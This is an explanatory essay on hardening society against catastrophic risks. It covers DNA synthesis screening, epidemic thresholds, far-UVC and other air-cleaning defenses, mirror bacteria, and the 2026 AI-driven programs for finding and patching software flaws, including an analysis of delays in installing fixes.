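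The EU proposal goes further than the American policy because it would cover every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU and allow fines of up to 5 percent of annual global revenue. In China, the large suppliers BGI and Tsingke belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, and attest that they follow its screening rules. India has the third-most suppliers of any country but no dedicated screening law.

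Foreign suppliers may still follow American rules to keep American customers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the US accounts for 30 to 40 percent of synthetic DNA purchases, and they think American requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders. The incentive works as it did in the experiment where people gave much more once keeping their money no longer left them better off. But it has little effect on suppliers with no American customers, and a well-informed buyer needs only one of them.

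### Benchtop synthesizers

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA inside the user's own laboratory, so no outside company sees the order. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, people without specialist training can now use these machines to assemble pieces several thousand nucleotides long. If the machines have no controls of their own, screening would have to cover every laboratory with a synthesizer instead of 700 companies. Bostrom would prefer that people not be able to buy synthesizers freely, and suggests leaving DNA synthesis to a small number of closely monitored providers.

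The alternative is to build screening into the machine. Under the new American policy, a certified machine must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. The EU proposal also requires built-in screening. If users can't remove it, this screening returns the decision from thousands of users to a few manufacturers. Manufacturers can also check who is buying the machine. CEP's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that James Diggans, one of Wittmann's co-authors, favors several layers of control of this kind.

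The American policy covers only new machines, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), so older ones remain a problem. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back, but doesn't require them to. Suppose laboratories own 10,000 synthesizers and 99 percent have a lock. The other 100 are still in use without one, and their owners know they're unlocked. A mail-order customer may have to guess which suppliers screen, but somebody with an unlocked machine is already in the last column of the table.

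### Ingredients that are already everywhere

Screening suits DNA because relatively few companies make it to order and a dangerous order usually differs from a harmless one. Screening would fail for the glass in "easy nukes" because many companies make glass, shops couldn't tell which sales were dangerous, and people already have the ingredients at home.

Real biology lies somewhere in between. Gronvall notes that screening does nothing about the many ways to modify DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. Each unlocked synthesizer also makes custom DNA a little easier to get without screening. Screening can therefore delay an attacker or force them onto a harder route, but how long it stays useful depends on how hard the other routes are. Gronvall considers it necessary but only one measure among many. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against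 a pandemic whether or not anyone had ordered the DNA for it.

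## Hardening against disease: air, masks and vaccines

A pathogen that someone makes and releases still has to spread from person to person. A vaccine, a mask or clean air that prevents one infection also prevents the infections that would have followed from it. Defense against a contagious disease can therefore be a threshold defense, which works without reaching everyone.

### The epidemic threshold

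Epidemiologists write R0 for the average number of people whom one patient infects when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. Suppose a measure reaches a share c of the population and prevents a share e of the infections its users would otherwise catch. Of the R0 people a patient would have infected, c × R0 use the measure, and it saves c × e × R0 of them. The new average is

R = R0(1 − ce)

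If R is above 1, each round of infections is larger than the last. If it is below 1, each round is smaller and the outbreak fades. Requiring R to be below 1 and rearranging gives the condition

ce > 1 − 1/R0

The coverage needed depends on how contagious the disease is and how well the measure works:

| R0 | 50% effective | 80% effective | 95% effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 42% | 35% |
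| 2.5 | impossible | 75% | 63% |
| 3 | impossible | 83% | 70% |
| 10 | impossible | impossible | 95% |

With an R0 of 3 and a measure that is 80 percent effective, about one person in six can skip it without the epidemic growing. With an R0 of 10, even full coverage leaves R at 2, so the epidemic keeps growing, though more slowly.

Two measures together can do what neither can do alone, because their effects multiply:

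R = R0(1 − c1e1)(1 − c2e2)

Suppose R0 is 10, and two measures each reach 90 percent of people and are 80 percent effective. Either one alone leaves R at 2.8. Both together bring it down to about 0.78 if people who refuse one measure are no more likely to refuse the other. If the same 10 percent of people refuse both, R is 1.36 and the epidemic grows. It therefore helps to combine a measure people have to wear, such as masks, with one already built into the rooms they enter, such as air filtration.

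The threshold also applies country by country. If R in one country is below 1, travelers can keep bringing the disease in without starting a large epidemic there. Each imported case leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases, counting itself, which is 10 cases if R is 0.9 and two if R is 0.5. A country that doesn't adopt these defenses therefore mostly endangers its own people, whereas one DNA supplier that screens carelessly can endanger everyone.

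### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that people mix evenly. With an R0 of 3, coverage of 90 percent and effectiveness of 80 percent, R is 0.84, low enough for an outbreak to die out. But if the 10 percent who aren't covered mostly meet one another, R among them stays close to 3. Most of them will catch the disease, and they will keep passing it to everyone else.

It also doesn't account for how many people are infected at the start. That number could be large if an attacker releases a pathogen in many places at once, or if the defense starts late. If 10,000 people already have the disease and R is 0.9, about 100,000 will have had it by the time the outbreak ends. If R is still above 1 and cases double every three days, starting with 10,000 infections instead of one gives the defenders about 40 fewer days.

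### Delay, detect, defend

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-founded SecureBio and the foundation behind SecureDNA, estimates in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates have the skills to assemble a virus from published instructions. He argues that no one has yet credibly identified a virus they could use to start a new pandemic. He wants to delay their access to such a virus through universal DNA screening, liability insurance for catastrophes, and a treaty against the experiments that would identify one. Meanwhile, governments would build systems to detect any new pathogen and stop people from catching it.

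Governments have usually prepared for pandemics by developing drugs and vaccines. Esvelt would keep funding these but does not want to rely on them. There is still no vaccine for HIV, and someone who chooses a pathogen deliberately can look for one that the known treatments don't stop. He prefers defenses that work without anyone knowing what the pathogen is:

| Measure | Who has to act | Must anyone identify the pathogen first? |
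|---|---|---|
| Respirators | Essential workers | No |
| Ventilation and filters | Building owners | No |
| Far-ultraviolet light | Building owners | No |
| Untargeted sequencing | Airports and laboratories | No |
| Rapid tests | Most of the population, often | Yes |
| Most vaccines | Developers, factories, clinics and patients | Yes |

Clean air works against any airborne pathogen, including ones nobody has thought of, so it could greatly shorten the million years of exposure that Sotos calculated. It does little against diseases that spread by water, insects or sex, and an attacker who knows this can look for a pathogen that spreads in one of those ways.

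### Respirators

Esvelt's preferred respirator has a battery-powered pump that pushes filtered air into a mask over the nose and mouth. He estimates that somebody sharing a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to up to 10,000 infectious units of virus. A respirator in perfect condition, with a high-efficiency filter, would let between one and six of them through, and he would add germicidal lights inside the device to inactivate the rest. These figures are calculations, and wearers can also infect themselves when they take off a contaminated mask.

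He would give respirators first to the people who keep a society supplied with food, water, power, policing and health care, who make up about 10 percent of the American population. He estimates that a stockpile for a slightly larger group, a seventh of the population, would cost under $300 per person. If he means per person equipped, covering a seventh of humanity would cost up to about $340 billion.

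Even perfect respirators for a seventh of the population would lower an R0 of 3 only to about 2.6, which would not stop an epidemic. But if respirators keep essential workers on the job, everyone else can stay at home without running out of food, and staying at home lowers R much further. Keeping those workers at work also guards against deaths from a loss of water or power. Both benefits depend on workers trusting the equipment enough to come in during a very deadly pandemic. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, a follow-up that Esvelt co-wrote with Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, also calls for equipment that people can trust.

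In 2022 nobody had developed a cost-effective respirator that met Esvelt's requirements. A June 2024 report by the nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity, quoted by Longterm Wiki, found that manufacturers could not produce enough high-quality respirators for future pandemics. A stockpile on the scale Esvelt wants is still a proposal.

### Ventilation and filters

Ventilation replaces the air in a room, and filters clean it. In a well-mixed room, the amount of virus in the air is roughly inversely proportional to the number of air changes per hour. According to *Exploring far-UVC Blueprint Biosecurity's 266 page report*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends at least five changes per hour, and operating rooms require 20. Going from five to 20 would cut the virus people breathe in from the shared air by about 75 percent.

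Esvelt notes that airliners, which exceed 20 air changes per hour while their ventilation is running, were considerably safer from Covid than other indoor spaces. But matching that rate in ordinary buildings is expensive and often noisy, and the extra air has to be heated or cooled. Ventilation also does little for two people talking face to face, because the virus reaches the listener before ventilation can remove it.

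### Far-ultraviolet light

Hospitals have used ultraviolet light to kill microbes for decades, but the conventional wavelength damages skin and eyes, so installers have to keep the beam away from people. Far-ultraviolet light, or far-UVC, has wavelengths of about 200 to 235 nanometers. The outermost layer of the skin and the film of tears over the eye absorb most of it before it reaches living cells. The light still penetrates viruses and bacteria because they are so small. Ceiling lamps can therefore treat the whole room while people are in it.

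*222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus* (Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of far-UVC lamps in a room at Columbia University where staff clean mouse cages. Used bedding there constantly releases a mouse virus into the air. The virus is harmless to people and somewhat harder to kill with far-UVC than influenza. The researchers ran four lamps every other week for four months. The air contained 99.8 percent less infectious virus when the lamps were on.

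The lamps worked better than the team's benchtop tests predicted. Based on those tests, a reduction that large would require far stronger light than anyone measured in the room. Uneven airflow may explain part of the difference, and the researchers think the tests may also have underestimated how easily the light kills the virus.

Reducing the amount of virus in the air may not reduce the number of people who get sick. In *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial of conventional ultraviolet devices in the corridors, lobbies and dining rooms of four Australian care homes, switching them on and off over 110 weeks. There were 227 respiratory infections with the devices on and 248 with them off, a reduction of about 9 percent that could easily be due to chance. A second analysis, added because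 the trial ran longer than planned, found a statistically significant reduction of 12.2 percent in infections per week.

The devices did not cover the residents' bedrooms. If people catch a tenth of their infections in the treated rooms, even a perfect device there prevents only a tenth of the total. In the threshold formula, c for a lamp is the share of all transmission that happens under it, which is harder to measure than floor area.

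A Danish trial of far-UVC itself had more dramatic results, but they are hard to believe. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ordinary care homes with one that had lamps in its common rooms and another that had them in the bedrooms as well. Residents of the home with lamps only in common rooms had 88 percent fewer hospital-treated infections than residents of the ordinary homes. In the home that also had lamps in the bedrooms, the reduction was only 31 percent and not statistically significant. The homes were not assigned at random, and the count included urinary infections, many of which come from the patient's own bacteria. The researchers, whose listed affiliations include the company that makes the lamps, call the results preliminary.

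*Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* is the protocol for a much better test. The trial randomly assigns sections of care homes to far-UVC lamps or to identical-looking lamps that emit only visible light, and compares respiratory illness over three years. Staff and residents are not told which lamps they have. In June 2026, Kristensen and colleagues knew of only one randomized trial of far-UVC in care homes, and it was still under way.

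The only evidence for whole populations comes from models. *Blueprint final report*, by the epidemic modelers at MRC-IDE, simulates far-UVC in schools, workplaces and leisure venues, but not in homes. In its simulations, lamps that are 80 percent effective and cover a random 10 percent of the floor area reduce total infections in an influenza-like epidemic by about 7 percent, or by about 13 percent if they are put in the riskiest places instead. At 60 percent coverage of the riskiest places, they prevent the epidemic entirely.

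The lamps never prevent an epidemic with an R0 of 2.5, similar to early Covid, even at 80 percent coverage. The simple formula predicts that they should, since 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.64 and the threshold is 0.60. One likely reason for the difference is that homes are untreated. If the lamps stop 64 percent of transmission outside homes and none inside, at least 94 percent of infections would have to happen outside homes for the lamps to prevent an epidemic. They still lower the peak by up to 60 percent, which would matter a great deal to hospitals.

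### Paying for lamps

Unlike most defenses, far-UVC benefits people without their doing anything or even knowing there is an outbreak. Building owners decide whether to install the lamps, so protection doesn't depend on the choices of billions of people. Employers also have a reason to buy them even without a pandemic. Esvelt estimates that common infectious diseases cost the United States about $2,000 per worker per year. If the lamps prevented enough colds and flu to pay for themselves, they would provide protection against a pandemic at no extra cost.

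In 2022, that was unlikely. Esvelt put the cost at $10,000 to $20,000 per 100 square meters per year. MRC-IDE assumes that workplaces have ten workers per 100 square meters, so the annual cost would be $1,000 to $2,000 per worker. To cover that cost, the lamps would have to prevent at least half of the losses from illness, but the devices in the Australian trial prevented about a tenth of infections. Esvelt hopes for cheaper light-emitting diodes, but their efficiency would have to improve at least fiftyfold.

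Safety limits are the other constraint. The usual international guideline allows 23 millijoules per square centimeter per day at 222 nanometers, and an American organization allows 478 on the skin. Esvelt thinks stopping a virus as contagious as measles between two people in conversation might take 1 millijoule per second. Over an eight-hour day that adds up to 28,800, about 60 times the American limit, so he suggests lamps that brighten only when somebody speaks or coughs. *Assessing the safety of new germicidal far-UVC technologies* finds that the evidence supports use within the existing guidelines, but that researchers still need to establish how far the dose could safely exceed them. Far-UVC also produces some ozone.

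Better evidence on far-UVC is a public good. Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* (2025) argues that no company can afford the studies that cautious public institutions expect. Blueprint Biosecurity published a plan in March 2025 to coordinate the research. A single funder could pay for the studies on behalf of every building owner in the world.

### Early detection

Most disease tests look for a particular pathogen. Untargeted sequencing instead reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater from an airport, and software looks for fragments that become exponentially more common. Anything that causes a pandemic contains genetic material and multiplies, so Esvelt argues that no pandemic pathogen, natural or engineered, could evade such a system. It would even detect a pathogen that, like HIV, spreads for years before people fall ill.

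He estimates that monitoring all 328 American ports of entry would cost under $1 billion a year. A basic global network at major air hubs might cost only tens of millions. Not every country would have to take part, because arriving passengers carry evidence of outbreaks in places that do no monitoring.

The fragments have to become fairly common before the software can detect a trend, so some people always catch the disease first. If cases double every three days, each three days of extra warning halves the number of people infected when the response begins. Esvelt would use the warning to send out the stockpiled respirators, start mass testing, and have phones alert people when the disease reaches their friends' friends. He expects testing and contact tracing to fail against influenza, which people often pass on about two and a half days after catching it.

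### Vaccines

Scientists can now design a vaccine within a day of reading a new virus's genome. Testing, approving, making and delivering it take much longer, as Sotos pointed out. The first Covid vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the genome to authorization. The G7 countries, including the United States, have set a goal of 100 days.

Esvelt argues that even 100 days is too slow. A hundred days after scientists in South Africa sequenced the Omicron variant of Covid in November 2021, it had infected a quarter of Americans and as many as half of Europeans. A virus released at several airports at once would have a head start on Omicron.

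He is right about vaccines used alone, but measures such as masks and cleaner air can slow an epidemic until a vaccine arrives, even if they don't bring R, the average number of people each case infects, below 1. Suppose each round of infection takes five days, so that 100 days is 20 rounds. If R is 3 and there are always more people to infect, one case leads to about 3.5 billion new cases in the twentieth round. If masks and cleaner air bring R down to 1.2, it leads to about 38. A vaccine that arrives on day 100 could end the slower epidemic but would be nearly useless against the faster one.

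Vaccines against whole families of viruses could be ready before an attack. Esvelt wants governments to develop and stockpile them, but he considers them unreliable because even a terrorist, if unusually competent, could get around a publicly known defense. That may be too pessimistic if only a few attackers are expected, since most would not be that competent.

### Mirror bacteria

These defenses are all designed for infections that people catch from each other. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has made, would pose a danger that doesn't come from other people's infections. Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would do the reverse.

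In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates and some who had hoped to create mirror organisms, warned in the journal *Science* against creating them. Such organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argues that immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules and might barely respond to reversed ones. In experiments, mirror proteins resist the breakdown that normally alerts immune cells, and they don't reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system clears them, but mirror bacteria might survive and multiply. The same weakness could affect animals and plants, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror ones.

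The epidemic formula would then be of little use, because mirror bacteria could persist in soil and water, and people might keep catching them even if no patient infected anyone else. Researchers could design antibiotics that work on them and crops that resist them, but Adamala and colleagues see no way to deploy such countermeasures throughout the world's ecosystems. Drugs might therefore save the patients who receive them while forests and fisheries still die.

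They therefore argue that research aimed at creating mirror bacteria should not be permitted and that funders should refuse to support it. They also want controls on a few of the steps that lead to them. Building in a safeguard, such as dependence on a nutrient not found in nature, would not be enough, because somebody else could remove it. They think these limits would sacrifice little, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules, including possible drugs, without any living organism. They recommend no new restrictions on that work.

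Adamala and colleagues acknowledge that their case rests on inference, and they say only that they cannot rule out a global catastrophe. Mirror bacteria would have trouble using many natural nutrients, but it is uncertain how much this would limit them. The most direct test would be to make one, which is what Adamala and colleagues want to prevent. But scientists can study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules without making anything alive, and the group invites evidence that would prove it wrong. According to *Mirror bacteria report call for a global discussion about possible risks* (2024), several of its members helped to plan meetings for 2025 at the Institut Pasteur in France, the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore to examine the findings and discuss how to prevent the risks.

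Restraint is more likely to work for mirror bacteria than for "easy nukes". In Think Global Health's *Mirror life addressing potential biothreat*, some of the same scientists estimate that mirror bacteria are 10 to 30 years away. Creating one would take large investments and major technical advances, so for now few laboratories could attempt it, and funders and colleagues would probably notice. Most scientists in those laboratories also mean well, so an advance agreement can bind them, as it can in cases of the unilateralist's curse. But every laboratory capable of the work has to keep the agreement, and once one publishes a method, many more will be able to follow it.

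## Hardening software: finding flaws and installing fixes

Programmers can fix flaws in software, whereas people can't rewrite their immune systems to recognize mirror bacteria. Many computer break-ins exploit a mistake in a program, and correcting it removes that way in from every machine where somebody installs the new version.

AI has made such flaws much easier to find for both attackers and defenders. Whether this makes software safer depends on how many flaws remain after both sides have searched and how many machines get the fixes.

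### When both sides improve

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask what happens to the offense-defense balance when attacker and defender both invest more. They use a contest success function, a formula that gives the attacker's expected success S for any investment A by the attacker and D by the defender:

E[S] = F(A, D)

The balance between attack and defense can change with the amount spent, though one common definition treats it as a fixed ratio. Under that definition, if an attacker needs $3 million to defeat a defender who spends $1 million, the attacker should need $6 million to defeat one who spends $2 million. A border wall doesn't fit this pattern. A wall that covers half the border is nearly useless because the attacker can go around it, so spending twice as much to close the gap makes the wall far more than twice as good. France fortified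 only part of its eastern border with the Maginot Line, and in 1940 the German invasion took advantage of the part left open.

For software, Garfinkel and Dafoe count "zero days", which are flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Let N be the number of flaws, and let one unit of effort find one flaw on average. As long as neither side's effort exceeds N, the attacker can expect to have

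E[S] = A × (N − D)/N

zero days. With ten flaws and one unit of effort on each side, the attacker expects 0.9 zero days. With five units each, the figure rises to 2.5. With nine units each it is back to 0.9, and with ten it is zero. Equal increases in effort therefore help the attacker up to the halfway point and the defender after that.

The early rise comes from "gap exploitation". When both sides find only a few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so the attacker can use nearly every flaw it finds. The later fall comes from defensive saturation. The number of flaws is finite, so a defender who finds almost all of them leaves very little for even an excellent attacker.

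Their model of a ground invasion has the same shape. An attacker can mass its troops at an unexpected point and break through, until the defender has enough soldiers to hold the whole front densely. They give four conditions that are together sufficient for this pattern, though not necessary:

1. *Local defense superiority.* If the defender fully covers a point, an attack there achieves almost nothing.
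2. *Defensive saturation.* With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
3. *Gap exploitation.* At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to succeed at one point or more.
4. *Aggregative success.* The whole attack fails if it fails everywhere, but achieves something if it succeeds anywhere.

The fourth condition makes the defense resemble a weakest link. Saturation allows the defender to win anyway, by leaving no weak links.

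Missile defense probably doesn't meet the saturation condition. If a warship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an even chance of hitting, a quarter of the missiles get through, which is 2.5 out of 10 or 25 out of 100. Saturating the sky would take so many interceptors that they would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect the attacker to benefit no matter how far both sides' missile numbers grow. The outcome is less clear for drone swarms, because defensive drones could coordinate closely, hover near the target and take on several attackers in turn, so they might be able to fill the airspace. Larger swarms would favor the attacker at first, and it is "plausible but far from certain" that they would eventually favor the defender.

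### Adding installation to the model

In the zero-day model, a flaw stops counting as soon as the defender finds it. A simplified version, which is not Garfinkel and Dafoe's own, makes it easy to add installation. Suppose a program has n flaws, the attacker finds each with a chance of a, and the defender finds and fixes each with a chance of d, all independently. The chance that the attacker has at least one way in is

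1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^n

If each fix reaches a given machine with a chance of only i, then d × i replaces d. For ten flaws and two equally good searchers, the chance of a breach is:

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Every fix reaches the machine | 90% of fixes do | 50% of fixes do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 61% | 63% |
| 50% | 94% | 96% | 99% |
| 99% | 9.5% | 68% | 99.9% |

The first column of results rises and then falls, as Garfinkel and Dafoe predict. In the second, missing one fix in ten removes most of the benefit of near-perfect discovery, and in the third that benefit never appears. If both sides find each flaw with chance x, and a share i of fixes reach the machine, the attacker's chance of being able to use any given flaw is x(1 − ix), which peaks at x = 1/(2i). When fewer than half of the fixes reach the machine, that peak lies above 100 percent, so better tools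 on both sides always help the attacker.

The table assumes that each machine misses fixes at random. If 90 percent of machines install every fix and the other 10 percent install none, the average chance of a breach is about 19 percent instead of 68 percent. But the machines without fixes are almost certain to have a usable flaw.

Publishing a fix can also help the attacker, because it reveals where the flaw was. Suppose a weak attacker would find only 10 percent of the flaws alone, the defender finds 99 percent, and 90 percent of fixes reach the machine. The attacker then has about a 10 percent chance of finding a way in. If the attacker also learns of each flaw from its published fix, the chance rises to about 65 percent.

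### Project Glasswing

Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude AI models, announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The project let selected organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, use its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic considered the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and did not release it to the public.

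Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated as high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain.

Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded how many of these open-source flaws had been through the process by 22 May. The dashboard of Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for 2 November:

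| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws that had been fixed doubled, from 6 to 12 percent, but the number still waiting for a fix tripled, to about 4,500. Finding flaws has become faster than dealing with them. By November, outside experts had reviewed only 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 94 percent of them. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. In May, serious flaws took an average of two weeks to fix, but that average can only have included flaws already fixed.

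Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has checked these claims against public records. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, against 629 on the company's dashboard. Garrity calls the result a staggering failure. But he also traced 442 entries in the main public catalog of software flaws to Anthropic, more than twice the number of fixes in the ledger, so the ledger is probably incomplete. The dashboard figure may be more accurate, though outsiders cannot verify all of it. The security expert Bruce Schneier made the same complaint about the May figures in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objecting that the company withholds details and asks people to trust it.

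The flaws may also be less serious than Anthropic first suggested. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. Of the 442 cataloged flaws, VulnCheck knew of only two that attackers had used.

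### Daybreak and Patch the Planet

OpenAI runs a similar program called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the company's Codex Security tool had scanned more than 30,000 collections of code. People had marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and software had classified over 500,000 as fixed. These totals are much larger than Glasswing's, but OpenAI doesn't say how serious the findings were or how many remained unfixed.

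The two programs' totals also come from different kinds of work. A company that scans its own code can immediately fix the flaws it finds. Anthropic has a product for this too, and customers used it to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, whereas open-source maintainers took until November to fix 629.

Patch the Planet, the part of Daybreak that serves open-source projects, pays experts to check findings and help write fixes. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, reports that the company's engineers submitted 64 proposed code changes to maintainers in the first week. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) reports 1,995 findings in 68 projects by 25 October, with 679 fixes written and 466 accepted. About 23 percent of findings had an accepted fix, which is some evidence that paying experts to check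 findings and help write fixes is effective.

Fast fixes can introduce new faults. Trail of Bits reviewed more than 130 of its accepted changes and found they had caused 21 new faults. Sixteen affected how a program worked, one affected its speed, and four affected building or testing it. None weakened security, but an administrator who has seen an update break something has a reason to test the next one before installing it.

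### Are defenders near saturation?

Commercial software companies are also fixing flaws at an unusual rate. Microsoft shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), compared with about 100 a month in 2025.

Defenders can't calculate how close they are to saturation because nobody knows the total number of flaws. Flaws found in Firefox suggest that they still have some way to go. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that an OpenAI model found 81 new flaws in the browser in November, months after Mozilla had fixed 271. Some of the 81 may be in newer code, but Firefox is one of the most closely examined programs in the world. The same model found 948 possible flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

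Garfinkel and Dafoe's basic model assumes that the flaws attackers find are unrelated to the ones defenders find. That looks less realistic than it did in 2019, because people using similar AI tools seem to find the same flaws. The developers of OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote computers, told users that researchers had independently rediscovered several bugs that AI tools had found. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. This could favor defenders, since Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that overlap makes each fix more likely to remove a flaw the attacker knows about.

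That works only if the fix arrives in time. Overlap also makes an attacker more likely to find a flaw while the report sits in a maintainer's queue.

### How long installation takes

The October 2026 fix to PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 percent of websites, shows the delays at each stage. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation had known about an underlying mistake since 2024 but had not found a way to exploit or fix it. On 11 August 2026, a researcher using an OpenAI model found that an attacker could exploit it. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how maintainers and security companies spent the next two months preparing a fix, while another company, Wiz, independently found the same flaws. The PHP Foundation released the corrected versions on 21 October, 71 days after the discovery.

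By then attackers were already trying to exploit the flaws. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded attempts on 17 October. It is unclear how the attackers had learned about the flaws.

IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* (2026) followed 87,865 websites that had not yet shown a fixed version on 22 October:

| Who installs the updates | Fixed after two days | Fixed after two weeks |
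|---|---|---|
| A hosting company, for its customers | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| The owner of each server | 12.5% | 22.7% |

The owners in the first row did not have to do anything. IPinfo picked five hosting networks that update PHP for their customers, so hosting companies in general may be slower. It also relied on the version numbers that websites report, and some Linux distributors fix a flaw without changing the version number. The true figure for the second row could therefore be higher, but it would have to be several times higher to match the first row.

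In the simplified model, the hosted sites can benefit when attackers and defenders both find more flaws. The owner-run sites are well below the one-half mark, so for at least the first two weeks after a fix, the same improvement helps their attackers.

About a week after the release, a wider count by the company Censys found 11.2 million PHP services with a fixed version and 32.5 million without. More than 60 million others did not reveal their version. Updates had also slowed, from about 4.3 million services on each of the first two days after the release to about 346,000 in the latest 24 hours, according to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* (2026). Of the 43 million services with a known version, about 24 million ran one so old that the PHP developers no longer issue official releases for it. The owners of these services would have to move to a newer version, which may break the website, or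 get a fix from someone else.

### Organizations that patch late

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that this is normal for most companies. They call firms with old software and few security staff "trailing-edge organizations". They cite a UK government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40 percent used two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password, and only 19 percent had given any staff security training in the past year.

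Organizations that neglect software security have often suffered little for it, because skilled attackers are scarce and choose profitable targets. If breaking into a small firm earns $5,000 on average but takes $20,000 worth of expert labor, criminals have no financial reason to do it. If AI reduces the labor cost to $1,000, the firm becomes a target even though its defenses haven't changed. Murphy and Stone expect AI to lower costs in this way and also to let attackers exploit new flaws sooner, so that today's best practice will be too slow.

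They raise the same objection to relying on Garfinkel and Dafoe's result. A defender reaches saturation only by investing, and many firms increase their spending only after an attack. Even a well-informed firm may spend too little, because its customers suffer part of the harm when their data leak.

Events since 2025 support the prediction about speed. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports Google's finding that at least one hostile operation no longer needs a person to turn a newly released fix into a working attack. The evidence on how many flaws attackers use is more reassuring. Hackaday reports that only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws cataloged in 2026 by mid-November were on the US government's list of flaws known to be under attack. It makes sense for anyone who can't keep up with every fix to install those 200 first. But a flaw gets onto the list only after somebody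 has exploited it, and a single flaw like the one in PHP can expose millions of machines.

### Ways to close the installation gap

*Automatic updates* require the least effort from owners. In October 2026 a researcher showed that eMudhra, an Indian company that vouches for the identity of websites, had generated several of its secret keys so badly that anyone could work them out and impersonate any website. One key was the number 4. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), Google's Chrome browser blocked the affected certificates within two hours of the report, and Mozilla did so in less than three. Users did not have to do anything. But plenty of other software also trusted those certificates, and much of it had no comparably fast way to block them.

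Mistakes and break-ins at a supplier are more dangerous when the supplier reaches many systems. IPinfo cites the US Director of National Intelligence as saying that patching kept some systems from restarting during a days-long outage of the NSA's internal network in November. An attacker who broke into the web company Optimizely planted malware on the sites of 178 organizations, including the BBC and CNN. Automatic updating relies on a few suppliers, instead of millions of owners, to install fixes. This solves most of the coverage problem but gives attackers a few very valuable targets.

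*Safer programming languages* such as Rust automatically rule out most mistakes in how a program handles memory. By a rough count, memory mistakes make up about 70 percent of the findings with public catalog entries on Anthropic's November dashboard, and both PHP flaws were of this type. A safer language would not have prevented the flaw that Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. That flaw let an attacker forge certificates because the software did not check them properly. Switching languages also requires rewriting decades of existing code and installing the new version on each machine.

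*Formal verification* goes further by proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. Murphy and Stone think this may become realistic for some well-equipped companies, but most firms depend on old software that nobody is likely to verify. A proof also covers only what the specification mentions. The browsers that trusted eMudhra's certificates were working as intended, so a proof of their code would not have revealed that the secret key was 4.

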